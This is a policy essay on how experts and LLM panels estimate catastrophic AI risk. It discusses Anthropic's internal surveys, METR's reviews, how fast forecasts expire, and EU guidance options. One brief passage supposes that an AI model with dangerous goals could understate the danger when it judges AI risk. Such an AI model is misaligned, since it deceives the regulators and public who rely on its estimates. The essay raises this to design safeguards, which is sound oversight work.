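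More recently, Anthropic has relied on something less formal than a survey. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the most significant factor in judging whether the model could replace its researchers is that staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to doing so. The company also describes examples of the model's weaknesses in general terms and reports the results of an internal test, but it doesn't explain how many people it asked, what it asked them or how much they disagreed. This is a step backwards, because METR could find the faults in the Opus 4.6 survey only by reading the questionnaire.

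The November card for Mythos 5.2 again concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees, though he thinks Anthropic usually gets such decisions right. The card also uses personal judgments in its biology section. After using the model, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without it. METR is sceptical of employees' answers to similar questions because its randomised trials suggest that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

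### Are insiders' estimates higher or lower?

Estimates of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research are the closest comparison. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 says the company also crosses its threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

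In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR worked out from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

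METR then investigated for 11 weeks. It had access to internal data and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

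The outsiders' estimate was slightly higher. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside METR's own range, which runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it matters only because the threshold is two. When the best estimate is that close to the threshold, a company can give a reasonable figure that falls on the side it prefers. The company also sets the threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

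Anthropic was less reassuring when it filed to sell shares to the public, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference may reflect new evidence, but a company that plays down a risk to investors can expect lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to prefer more pessimistic wording than its safety team might use.

Individual employees often give higher figures than outsiders. Five of the 16 employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 at first rated it as more capable than Anthropic or METR eventually did. In an earlier system card, heavy users of Anthropic's models reported that their output had increased by a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by wunan didn't believe these figures. Some of the highest public estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from people at the company. Brinsa notes that in September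 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, naming AI's role in building its successors as his first concern. That is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to make the risk look small.

Insiders may therefore tend to rate AI in general as more powerful and dangerous than outsiders do, while companies judge their own models to be just below the thresholds that would trigger new obligations. Conflicts of interest could explain this pattern, but so could insiders knowing more, or people who already hold these beliefs being more likely to join AI companies. The evidence is too weak to separate these explanations because nearly all of it comes from one company, the questions differ, and METR's figure depends on data that Anthropic supplied. A fair test would put the same question to employees and outsiders who had seen the same evidence. Guidance could make such tests routine by asking organisers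 to report the two groups' answers separately.

### What each remedy costs in knowledge

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it loses almost no knowledge because everyone stays on the panel. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tell readers that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. This is useful, but readers still can't tell whether the reviewers softened anything to avoid a veto or redaction. Similarly, knowing that an expert owns shares doesn't reveal their *c*, so nobody can work back from a reported 5% to a belief of 10%.

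Excluding an expert who has a stake removes the conflict of interest, but it also removes everything that person knows. This can work well when the job doesn't depend on private information. The AI Office chose the people who led the drafting of its Code partly for their lack of financial interests, according to its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Estimating the risk from an unreleased model does depend on private information. Suppose someone with all the evidence and no stake would say 10%, an insider shades this to 5%, and an honest outsider who lacks the evidence is typically wrong by ten percentage points. The insider is then the better source, despite the conflict. Averaging the estimates of four such outsiders would do about as well if their errors were independent, because it would halve the typical error, but people who are missing the same evidence tend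 to make the same mistake.

Organisers can try to balance a panel so that its members' interests cancel out. Suppose three employees and three campaigners all believe a risk is 10%. If the employees report 5% and the campaigners report 15%, the average is still 10%. But this works only if the stakes are equal. If the campaigners' stakes were twice as large, they would report 20% and the average would be 12.5%, and the organisers would have no way of knowing it was too high. Balancing also uses up seats, so this panel of six would have no room for a virologist with no strong feelings about AI companies.

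Anonymity helps most when experts fear for their careers or friendships. It doesn't remove the financial incentive of owning shares, because an employee who owns them benefits from a lower group estimate whether or not anyone knows how they answered. It is also hard to achieve in a survey of 16 colleagues, and Anthropic knew which five to message. It also stops readers from checking an expert's qualifications or interests. An outside organiser could keep a private record of the names and publish each answer with only the expert's field and type of employer, though in a small field that may be enough to identify some people.

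The EU is developing independence tests for the outside organisations that evaluate models for providers. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had selected participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some of them will presumably be scored under the test they advised on. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office published a report on the workshop in October and warned that its views may change.

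A strict test of independence could exclude some of the most knowledgeable evaluators. METR, for example, accepts free use of companies' models, which is a kind of financial benefit, but it would struggle to test the models without using them. A score could work better than a pass or fail, because the AI Office could then accept slightly less independence in return for much more skill.

The tests also leave two large gaps. First, the tests cover only the organisations that evaluate models, so a provider could hire an independent evaluator and still have its own staff estimate the probability of harm. Second, the workshop was not meant to cover the AI Act's scientific panel or the independent experts the Commission itself may appoint, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

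The most promising remedy is to have insiders present evidence but not judge it, like the proponents in earthquake studies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guidelines also separate the team that makes the assessment from the study's sponsor and peer reviewers. When Anthropic writes a Risk Report, it does all of these jobs except some of the peer review. Under the nuclear model, its researchers would present their evidence and answer questions, and people without a stake would give the probabilities.

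The panel would still miss some knowledge. A researcher who has worked with a model for a month may have a good sense of its limits that they can't put into a presentation, and the company would choose much of what the panel sees. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can learn a lot with enough access, though it took 11 weeks and Anthropic released a new model during that time.

The public may also see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for a good deal. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which could let a regulator see evidence that the public can't.

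Guidance could also have insiders write down their own probabilities before the panel answers, and have organisers publish these separately and leave them out of the panel's result. If the insiders say 2% and the panel says 10%, the regulator can ask the insiders what they know that the panel doesn't, and request the evidence for it.

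## How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Even a panel of honest, well-calibrated experts can take so long that some of the evidence they relied on is out of date by the time they finish. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

An estimate stays useful until new evidence would change it enough to change the decision, so its useful life depends on the decision as much as on the evidence. For the regulator who could delay a model at a cost of $20 billion, the delay is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 4%. If new evidence keeps raising the panel's estimate by half every six months, an estimate that starts at 0.5% takes about 31 months to reach 4%, while one that starts at 3% takes just over four months. If the panel needed four months to produce the 3%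 estimate, using evidence gathered at the start, the regulator would have about a week to act on it. An estimate that starts at 10% and keeps rising doesn't go out of date in this sense, because the regulator would order the delay either way.

### How fast the models change

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months, which is 3.2 during a six-month elicitation and about 10 in a year. The volcanic study at Yucca Mountain took two and a half years. Time horizons would grow by a factor of about 300 during a study that long, if the trend lasted.

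The estimated growth rate has gone out of date too. Data that METR published in March 2025 showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Time horizons were then about an hour, so that rate implied about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by 10%, time horizons still grow 8- to 13-fold in a year. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

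A tenfold increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Real work may also differ from the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

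An expert shouldn't triple an estimate of catastrophic risk every six months just because time horizons have tripled. But if an estimate rests on what models can't do, the expert should revisit it after six months, even if Naam is right about how models perform in practice.

### Forecasts that didn't last

Some forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive have gone out of date within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20–80% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The record at the time was about 5 hours. Fifty days later, after METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

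The January forecast may have been better than it looked in March. Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours for November, which is close to Cotra's original median, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR's estimate for the new model was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasters can revise too quickly as well as too slowly, so an organiser shouldn't replace an estimate every time a striking number appears.

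The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has published several revisions of its timelines this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

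Less than three months later they changed their dates sharply. METR had estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. This time they forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed.

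The change between Kokotajlo's August and November forecasts would matter to a legislator. The pending New York bill on minimum standards would give regulators until July 2028 to write their rules. The rules would probably be ready before a superhuman AI researcher exists if the August forecast is right, but probably only afterward if the November forecast is.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its forecast for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several more revisions, along with the views of many sceptics. These revisions are not all independent confirmation, because many of them respond to the same METR report. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence behind that report has several plausible interpretations.

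Part of a revision can also come from a change of method. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date, and the medians ran from February 2027 to mid-2028, even though the forecasters had much the same evidence each time. Guidance could recommend that organisers run the old method on the new evidence before introducing a new one, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the method.

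Benchmark scores can go out of date just as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported, and ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Experts given the March result in an evidence file would have had good reason to think that AI was bad at unfamiliar problems, but they would have had to drop that argument by November.

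### Questions that last longer

Not every estimate goes out of date this quickly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards an earlier date for AI fully automating AI research, but moved only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The METR report contained a good deal of evidence about how close automation is, but much less about whether a shortage of computing power would slow progress afterwards.

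The second question is conditional, because it asks what would happen if AI reached a stated level. Organisers can use the same idea for the risk of attacks. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in a year, given that the best available model can reliably do hacking tasks of a certain length. The experts say 0.1% if the longest such task would take a skilled person a day, 1% if it would take a week and 5% if it would take a month. In January they also forecast where the best model will be at the end of the year:

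| Best model can do tasks of | Chance of an attack | Forecast in January | Forecast in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.1% | 70% | 0% |
| A week | 1% | 25% | 60% |
| A month | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall risk | | 0.57% | 2.6% |

The overall risk is the sum, across all levels, of the chance of reaching a level multiplied by the chance of an attack at that level. In June a company releases a model that can do week-long tasks, and the overall risk more than quadruples, even though none of the experts has changed their mind about attackers. The new model is strong evidence about which row of the table applies but weak evidence about what criminals would do in that row, so an analyst can update the total in an afternoon without consulting the experts again.

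SaferAI built its cyber risk models to work this way, with experts giving estimates for benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. The estimates apply only to AI models whose abilities fall within the range of those tasks. If the hardest task would take a month and a new model can do tasks that take a year, the panel's estimates don't cover that model. Organisers should therefore ask about levels well beyond current models, even though experts will find those harder to imagine.

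They also need to define the condition as carefully as the event. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. If an expert had been asked what would happen "if a model scores above 90%", without specifying the setup, nobody could say whether the condition had been met.

Conditional answers eventually go out of date, because attackers learn and companies improve their defences. Meeting the condition can also mean less than the experts assumed, as may have happened with the virology test that AI passed before the biosecurity study came out. Even so, an estimate of the chance of an attack at a given capability level should usually stay accurate longer than a forecast of when models will reach that level.

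### Replacing the experts with language models

Another response to fast change is to make elicitation cheap enough for organisers to repeat whenever they like. One way is to use an LLM panel, in which language-model instances answer the elicitation questions in place of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz call their version Scalable Delphi.

The organiser writes the question and gathers the evidence, then asks a language model to answer in several roles. The cybersecurity panel has five roles, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each instance of the model gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons without seeing the others' answers. Another instance, the mediator, summarises the estimates and arguments without saying which panellist gave them. The panellists then revise their answers, and a program takes the mean or median.

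Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether such panels could predict facts. They took published results for AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results, out of a maximum of 1. They were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other results.

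Most of this impressive accuracy came from knowing the agents' names. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. The panels evidently knew a lot about how capable each named model was, which is different from knowing how often criminals succeed. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A regulator assessing a new frontier model will often be in that position. The test also used only one round of answers, so it provides no evidence that the discussion helps.

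The panels' ranges were worse than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as calibrated intervals.

They then compared the LLM panels with human experts. In the malware pilot described earlier, two groups of human experts had disagreed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of the more worried group, and Opus 4.1's was about 13 points away from it. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the LLM panels were close to the human medians on probabilities but further away on quantities such as the number of attackers. They also had LLMs repeat a 2019 elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, the LLM medians were around 65 millimetres and the human median was 120. The LLMs generally agreed with people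 most on questions close to known figures and least on distant or extreme cases, which include most questions about catastrophe.

A mistake in the ransomware study shows an advantage and a danger of the method. The panellists were given a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the payment, but most panellists started from the product of the two, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this in the written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again, and the gap largely closed. Reconvening human experts would have taken far longer. But Lorenz and Fritz had a human panel and a known baseline to compare with, and in a study without either, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

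Because these panels are easy to repeat, a developer could also cheat by running one 20 times with slightly different wording and publishing only the lowest result. Guidance could require organisers to register the models, the wording and the number of runs in advance, and to publish every run.

### A weekly estimate of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has taken this idea furthest. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard called AIRO, which it describes in *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, four frontier models search the web and submit probabilities for a list of disasters, with short reasons and their main sources. The institute picks the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and allows one model per family. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

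The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates for 10 September. They can be set beside those of the human experts in the institute's LEAP surveys, who had answered a similar question in May and June. The event is a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
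| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). In a conditional question from AIRO, each model assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster than expected over the next six months, reaching the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%.

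Updating an estimate every week keeps it current, but the estimate can also change just because the set of models has changed. Suppose the two middle estimates for 2050 were 5% and 7%. If a new model that estimated 8% replaced Opus 5, the median would jump from 6% to 7.25% overnight. Whenever the set changes, the institute could avoid confusion by running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

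The reason to trust AIRO is that AI has become good at forecasting. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. But this evidence has the same weakness as human forecasters' record on short-range questions.

### Should AI judge the risk from AI?

The most natural objection to LLM panels is that they are circular, because the developer that trains the model has a stake in the answer. A model with dangerous goals might also understate the danger.

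AIRO provides no sign of this so far, as its estimates are higher than the human experts' at all three dates. That isn't much reassurance, since the experts' estimates could be far too low. A more useful safeguard is to keep a model off any panel that assesses its own release, and to include models from developers with different interests. All four of AIRO's launch models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. An organiser could add open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of these, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the frontier models in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests. Outsiders could also rerun an open-weight model years later to check a result, even if its developer had stopped offering it.

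I think shared training data is a more serious problem. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes, and giving them different roles does little to change this. In the ransomware study, two roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before the mediator's feedback and 0.5 points after it. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after.

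Under a standard formula, if *n* panellists are equally accurate and the correlation between any two panellists' errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five panellists are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, five are equivalent to 2.8. Nobody knows the correlation for questions about AI catastrophe, but the figures on roles suggest that an organiser should spend money on more base models instead of more personas.

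Human experts' errors aren't independent either. But LLM panels that can search the web have an extra problem, because they can find the human estimates that people later use to check them. They can also repeat mistakes they find online. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, when he gave it for things going "really, really badly". A model that relied on this post would attach his estimate to the wrong event.

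Relying on language models also raises a question of legitimacy. If a government bans a product or accepts a risk of mass death, the public can reasonably ask who made the judgment, and the median estimate of four chatbots is a poor answer. Under NRC guidance, experts should stand behind their judgments by name, but a language model has no reputation or job at stake. Defenders can fairly reply that officials already use computer models of floods and epidemics and remain responsible for what they decide, provided the panel only informs a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human elicitation, and Lorenz and Fritz intend theirs to fill in the parts of a risk model from evidence that someone supplies.

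### Expiry dates and triggers

Guidance that takes years to write would be out of date on the day it appeared if it told organisers which benchmark to use. Advice to define the event, record individual answers and check that everyone has understood the question would last much longer. For example, the language models that misread the ransom question in 2026 made much the same kind of mistake as the NRC's human experts. An authority could put the benchmarks and capability levels in an annex that it revises every few months, and leave the rest unchanged.

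Because AI changes fast, guidance should not treat an elicitation as finished once the organisers publish it. Each estimate should have an expiry date, after which nobody relies on it without a fresh check. Cotra's forecast felt out of date after 50 days and the AI Futures Project's August forecast lasted 86, so three months seems about right for forecasts of when AI will reach a capability. Answers to conditional questions might last a year. The regulator should shorten these periods when an estimate is close to the break-even point, and can lengthen them when it is far away.

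With only an expiry date, an estimate would be reopened too late after a sudden surprise, so organisers should also agree on triggers, which are events that reopen it early. Organisers can find triggers by asking the experts what evidence would move their answers past the break-even point. Any outcome that the panel considered very unlikely is also a good trigger. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied, and the team published new forecasts five days after the report.

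Too many triggers would cause frequent false alarms. If organisers watch ten independent events and the panel correctly gives each a 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one will happen by luck. With a 1% chance for each, this falls to about 10%. An LLM panel could also serve as a trigger. If its weekly estimate doubled and stayed there for a month with the same models on the panel, the organisers would have good reason to ask people again, without having to accept the new number.

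When a trigger goes off, the organisers wouldn't need to repeat the whole elicitation. They could first update the capability forecast and combine it with the existing conditional answers, then reconvene the experts only if the total came near the break-even point or the conditional answers were in doubt. This would save a lot of time, since SaferAI's ransomware elicitation took eight weeks. But someone has to watch for the triggers and keep the old questions and answers in usable order, which a team that disbands after its report can't do. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models over time.

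## Who could issue guidance, and how binding it should be

Triggers and expiry dates are only useful if some organisation is still monitoring for them. A regulator, a government AI institute, a standards body or an industry group could do this and also write the guidance. They differ mostly in what they can do to a developer that ignores the guidance.

Suppose an authority wants organisers to take the median of the experts' answers, but a developer would rather give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. A binding rule would forbid this. Under guidance like the NRC's, the developer could use its own weights if it explained why they were at least as good as the median. A reporting standard would allow any weights but require the developer to disclose the individual answers, so that others could calculate the median. Under purely voluntary industry practice, the developer could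 use any weights and decide whether to disclose the answers.

### What each body can do in late 2026

The European Commission has the most power. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

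But the Commission uses these powers to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't prescribe a way of eliciting probabilities. The AI Office couldn't make a method compulsory by adding it to the Code, either. In its answers to common questions about the Code, the European Commission explains that it will invite signatories to sign any updated version, and that they can withdraw at any time. A compulsory method would probably need new legislation. (New York's pending bill on minimum standards might provide an opening there, since it would have regulators write rules on unreasonable risk.)

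A compulsory method would also be a mistake at the moment. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe mostly expected the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions, and saw this as an advantage. If two such models agree, people can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, analysts learn which assumption matters. At Paducah, for example, a third analysis exposed an assumption that both earlier earthquake studies shared. A regulator that imposes one method makes such discoveries less likely.

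Guidance that allows departures is much easier to issue. The Commission says the AI Office may publish guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, and "state of the art" is an obvious candidate. A recent model is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. A similar report on estimating risk could borrow much from the NRC and EFSA.

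Such a report would also affect companies that haven't signed the Code. They have to explain to the AI Office how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by listing the gaps between those measures and the Code's.

The AI Office has been paying outside groups for much of the raw material. It offered €9 million in six lots for technical help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). One group of contractors, which includes SaferAI, will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the announcement *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consultancy Technopolis Group is developing a way to model the broader risks that general-purpose models pose to society.

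These contracts could produce an official method by accident. If the AI Office checks providers' estimates against a risk model that SaferAI built, providers will have good reason to copy SaferAI's approach, even if nobody consulted them about it. Contractors that sell a method also benefit when guidance recommends it. The AI Office could address both problems by publishing draft guidance and inviting criticism.

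The British and American institutes have expertise but seem to lack the power to make a developer follow an elicitation procedure. The UK's AI Security Institute commissions threat models, and SecureBio (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hired it to develop biological evaluations. Guidance from either institute would start as advice that people could ignore, much like the EPA's white paper. The guidance would matter more if the AI Office announced that it would accept studies that followed the guidance.

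A reporting standard could come from the AI Office or from the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which have permanent seats on the forum that advises the Commission on the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Existing international standards are very general. ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing AI risk, and IEC 31010 describes the Delphi method along with dozens of other techniques, but a provider could follow both and still report a catastrophic risk as "moderate".

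Standards bodies tend to be slow, so the AI Office might do better to write a template itself. It has already drafted one for a different duty, assessing how certain high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has asked for volunteers to test it. Once the template is final, the organisations it covers will have to use it.

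The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be the most natural source of voluntary guidance. It has published reports on how developers assess capabilities and set thresholds, and its members know better than any regulator which questions their staff can answer. But it can't fine anyone, and its members would be writing rules for estimates in which they all have a stake. Even so, a common form agreed by the companies might have prevented Anthropic from using a survey whose lowest answer option was "<50% chance".

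An international body could eventually take over issuing guidance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a plan for a global organisation that would keep watch on AI safety. Finland and Norway are leading the effort, and 20 more countries have signed the proposal. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so guidance from such a body is probably some way off.

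### Who has asked for guidance

The closest published calls for guidance are mostly about reporting. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers report biological uplift in a standardised format, because their methods, baselines and formats differ too much to compare. It adds that some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. (GovAI is also a subcontractor in the FAR.AI group.) Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, point out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and make seven recommendations towards one.

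In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain instead ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about themselves, since the most demanding duties depend on those claims. Verification would be easier if providers had to state their claims in a form that someone could check.

None of these is a call for guidance on expert elicitation specifically. Nobody seems to have published a case against such guidance either, but Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object, because they don't think policy should rest on these probabilities at all.

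### The AI Office's pooled forecasts

On 27 March 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed a plan that would amount to a small shared elicitation. Providers would all answer the same questions about future risks, perhaps twice a year, and the AI Office would pool and anonymise the answers.

The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision since. The signatories' taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July, which covered the safety and copyright chapters of the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that participants talked about monitoring models after release and about clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor has, but it doesn't mention forecasting. The meeting closed with an update on current initiatives, which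 may have included the plan, but the plan is still only a proposal.

The proposal is good because common questions would make providers' forecasts comparable. Twice a year is a little slow, since forecasts of this kind may be reliable for only about three months, but an agreed list of triggers could prompt updates in between.

If answers are anonymous, nobody can check a provider's calibration or ask it to learn from its mistakes. The AI Office should therefore keep a record of who gave which answer, even if it doesn't publish the names.

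With so few respondents, pooling may not do much to hide individual answers anyway. Suppose eight providers give an average probability of 10%. A ninth joins for the next round and the average rises to 12%. If the original eight haven't changed their answers, the ninth must have answered 9 × 12 − 8 × 10, or 28%. The AI Office could make individual answers harder to work out by publishing only the median and a range at first, then releasing the individual answers a year later, when they would be less useful to competitors.

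### A question that providers could answer

Here is how the AI Office might word one question about cyberattacks:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | In tests by the AI Office, a general-purpose model from any developer takes full control of the practice network described in the annex, without human help, in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The testers switch off the model's refusals and spend up to €1,000 per attempt. |
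| Date | The day on which the tenth attempt ends. Any day after 31 December 2030 counts as "later". Answers are due on 1 February 2027. |
| Quantiles | The dates by which you think there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that this will have happened. |
| Evidence file | Every model's results on the practice network up to 11 January 2027. Tick the box if you relied on anything else. |
| Respondent | Three employees of each provider who build or test models. Each answers alone. A panel of outsiders answers the same question, and the AI Office reports its answers separately. |
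| Aggregation rule | For each quantile, the median of the three answers within a provider, then the median across providers. |

If the AI Office instead asked when AI will be able to "carry out serious cyberattacks", some providers would answer that it already can. The number of successes required also matters a lot. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, but only a 0.6% chance of succeeding in all ten. Two respondents who agreed completely about AI could give dates years apart if one assumed the looser test and the other the stricter one.

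The cutoff on the last day of 2030 allows a question to be scored even if the event never happens. Providers also need a common deadline for their answers. Otherwise, one might reply in January and another in April, after a big release, and the AI Office would mistake the effect of the news for a disagreement.

If the form asked only for "your forecast", one provider could send the date by which it thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening, while another sent its median date. If both thought there was a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by June 2028, their answers would be a year apart even though they agreed.

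The evidence file can't make everyone equally well informed, because a provider may have an unreleased model far ahead of anything in the file. The tick box at least shows which providers this might apply to. If the providers who ticked it gave much earlier dates than the rest, the AI Office would know where to send its next request for information. Without a file, it couldn't tell whether the gap came from private evidence or from some providers not having read the public results.

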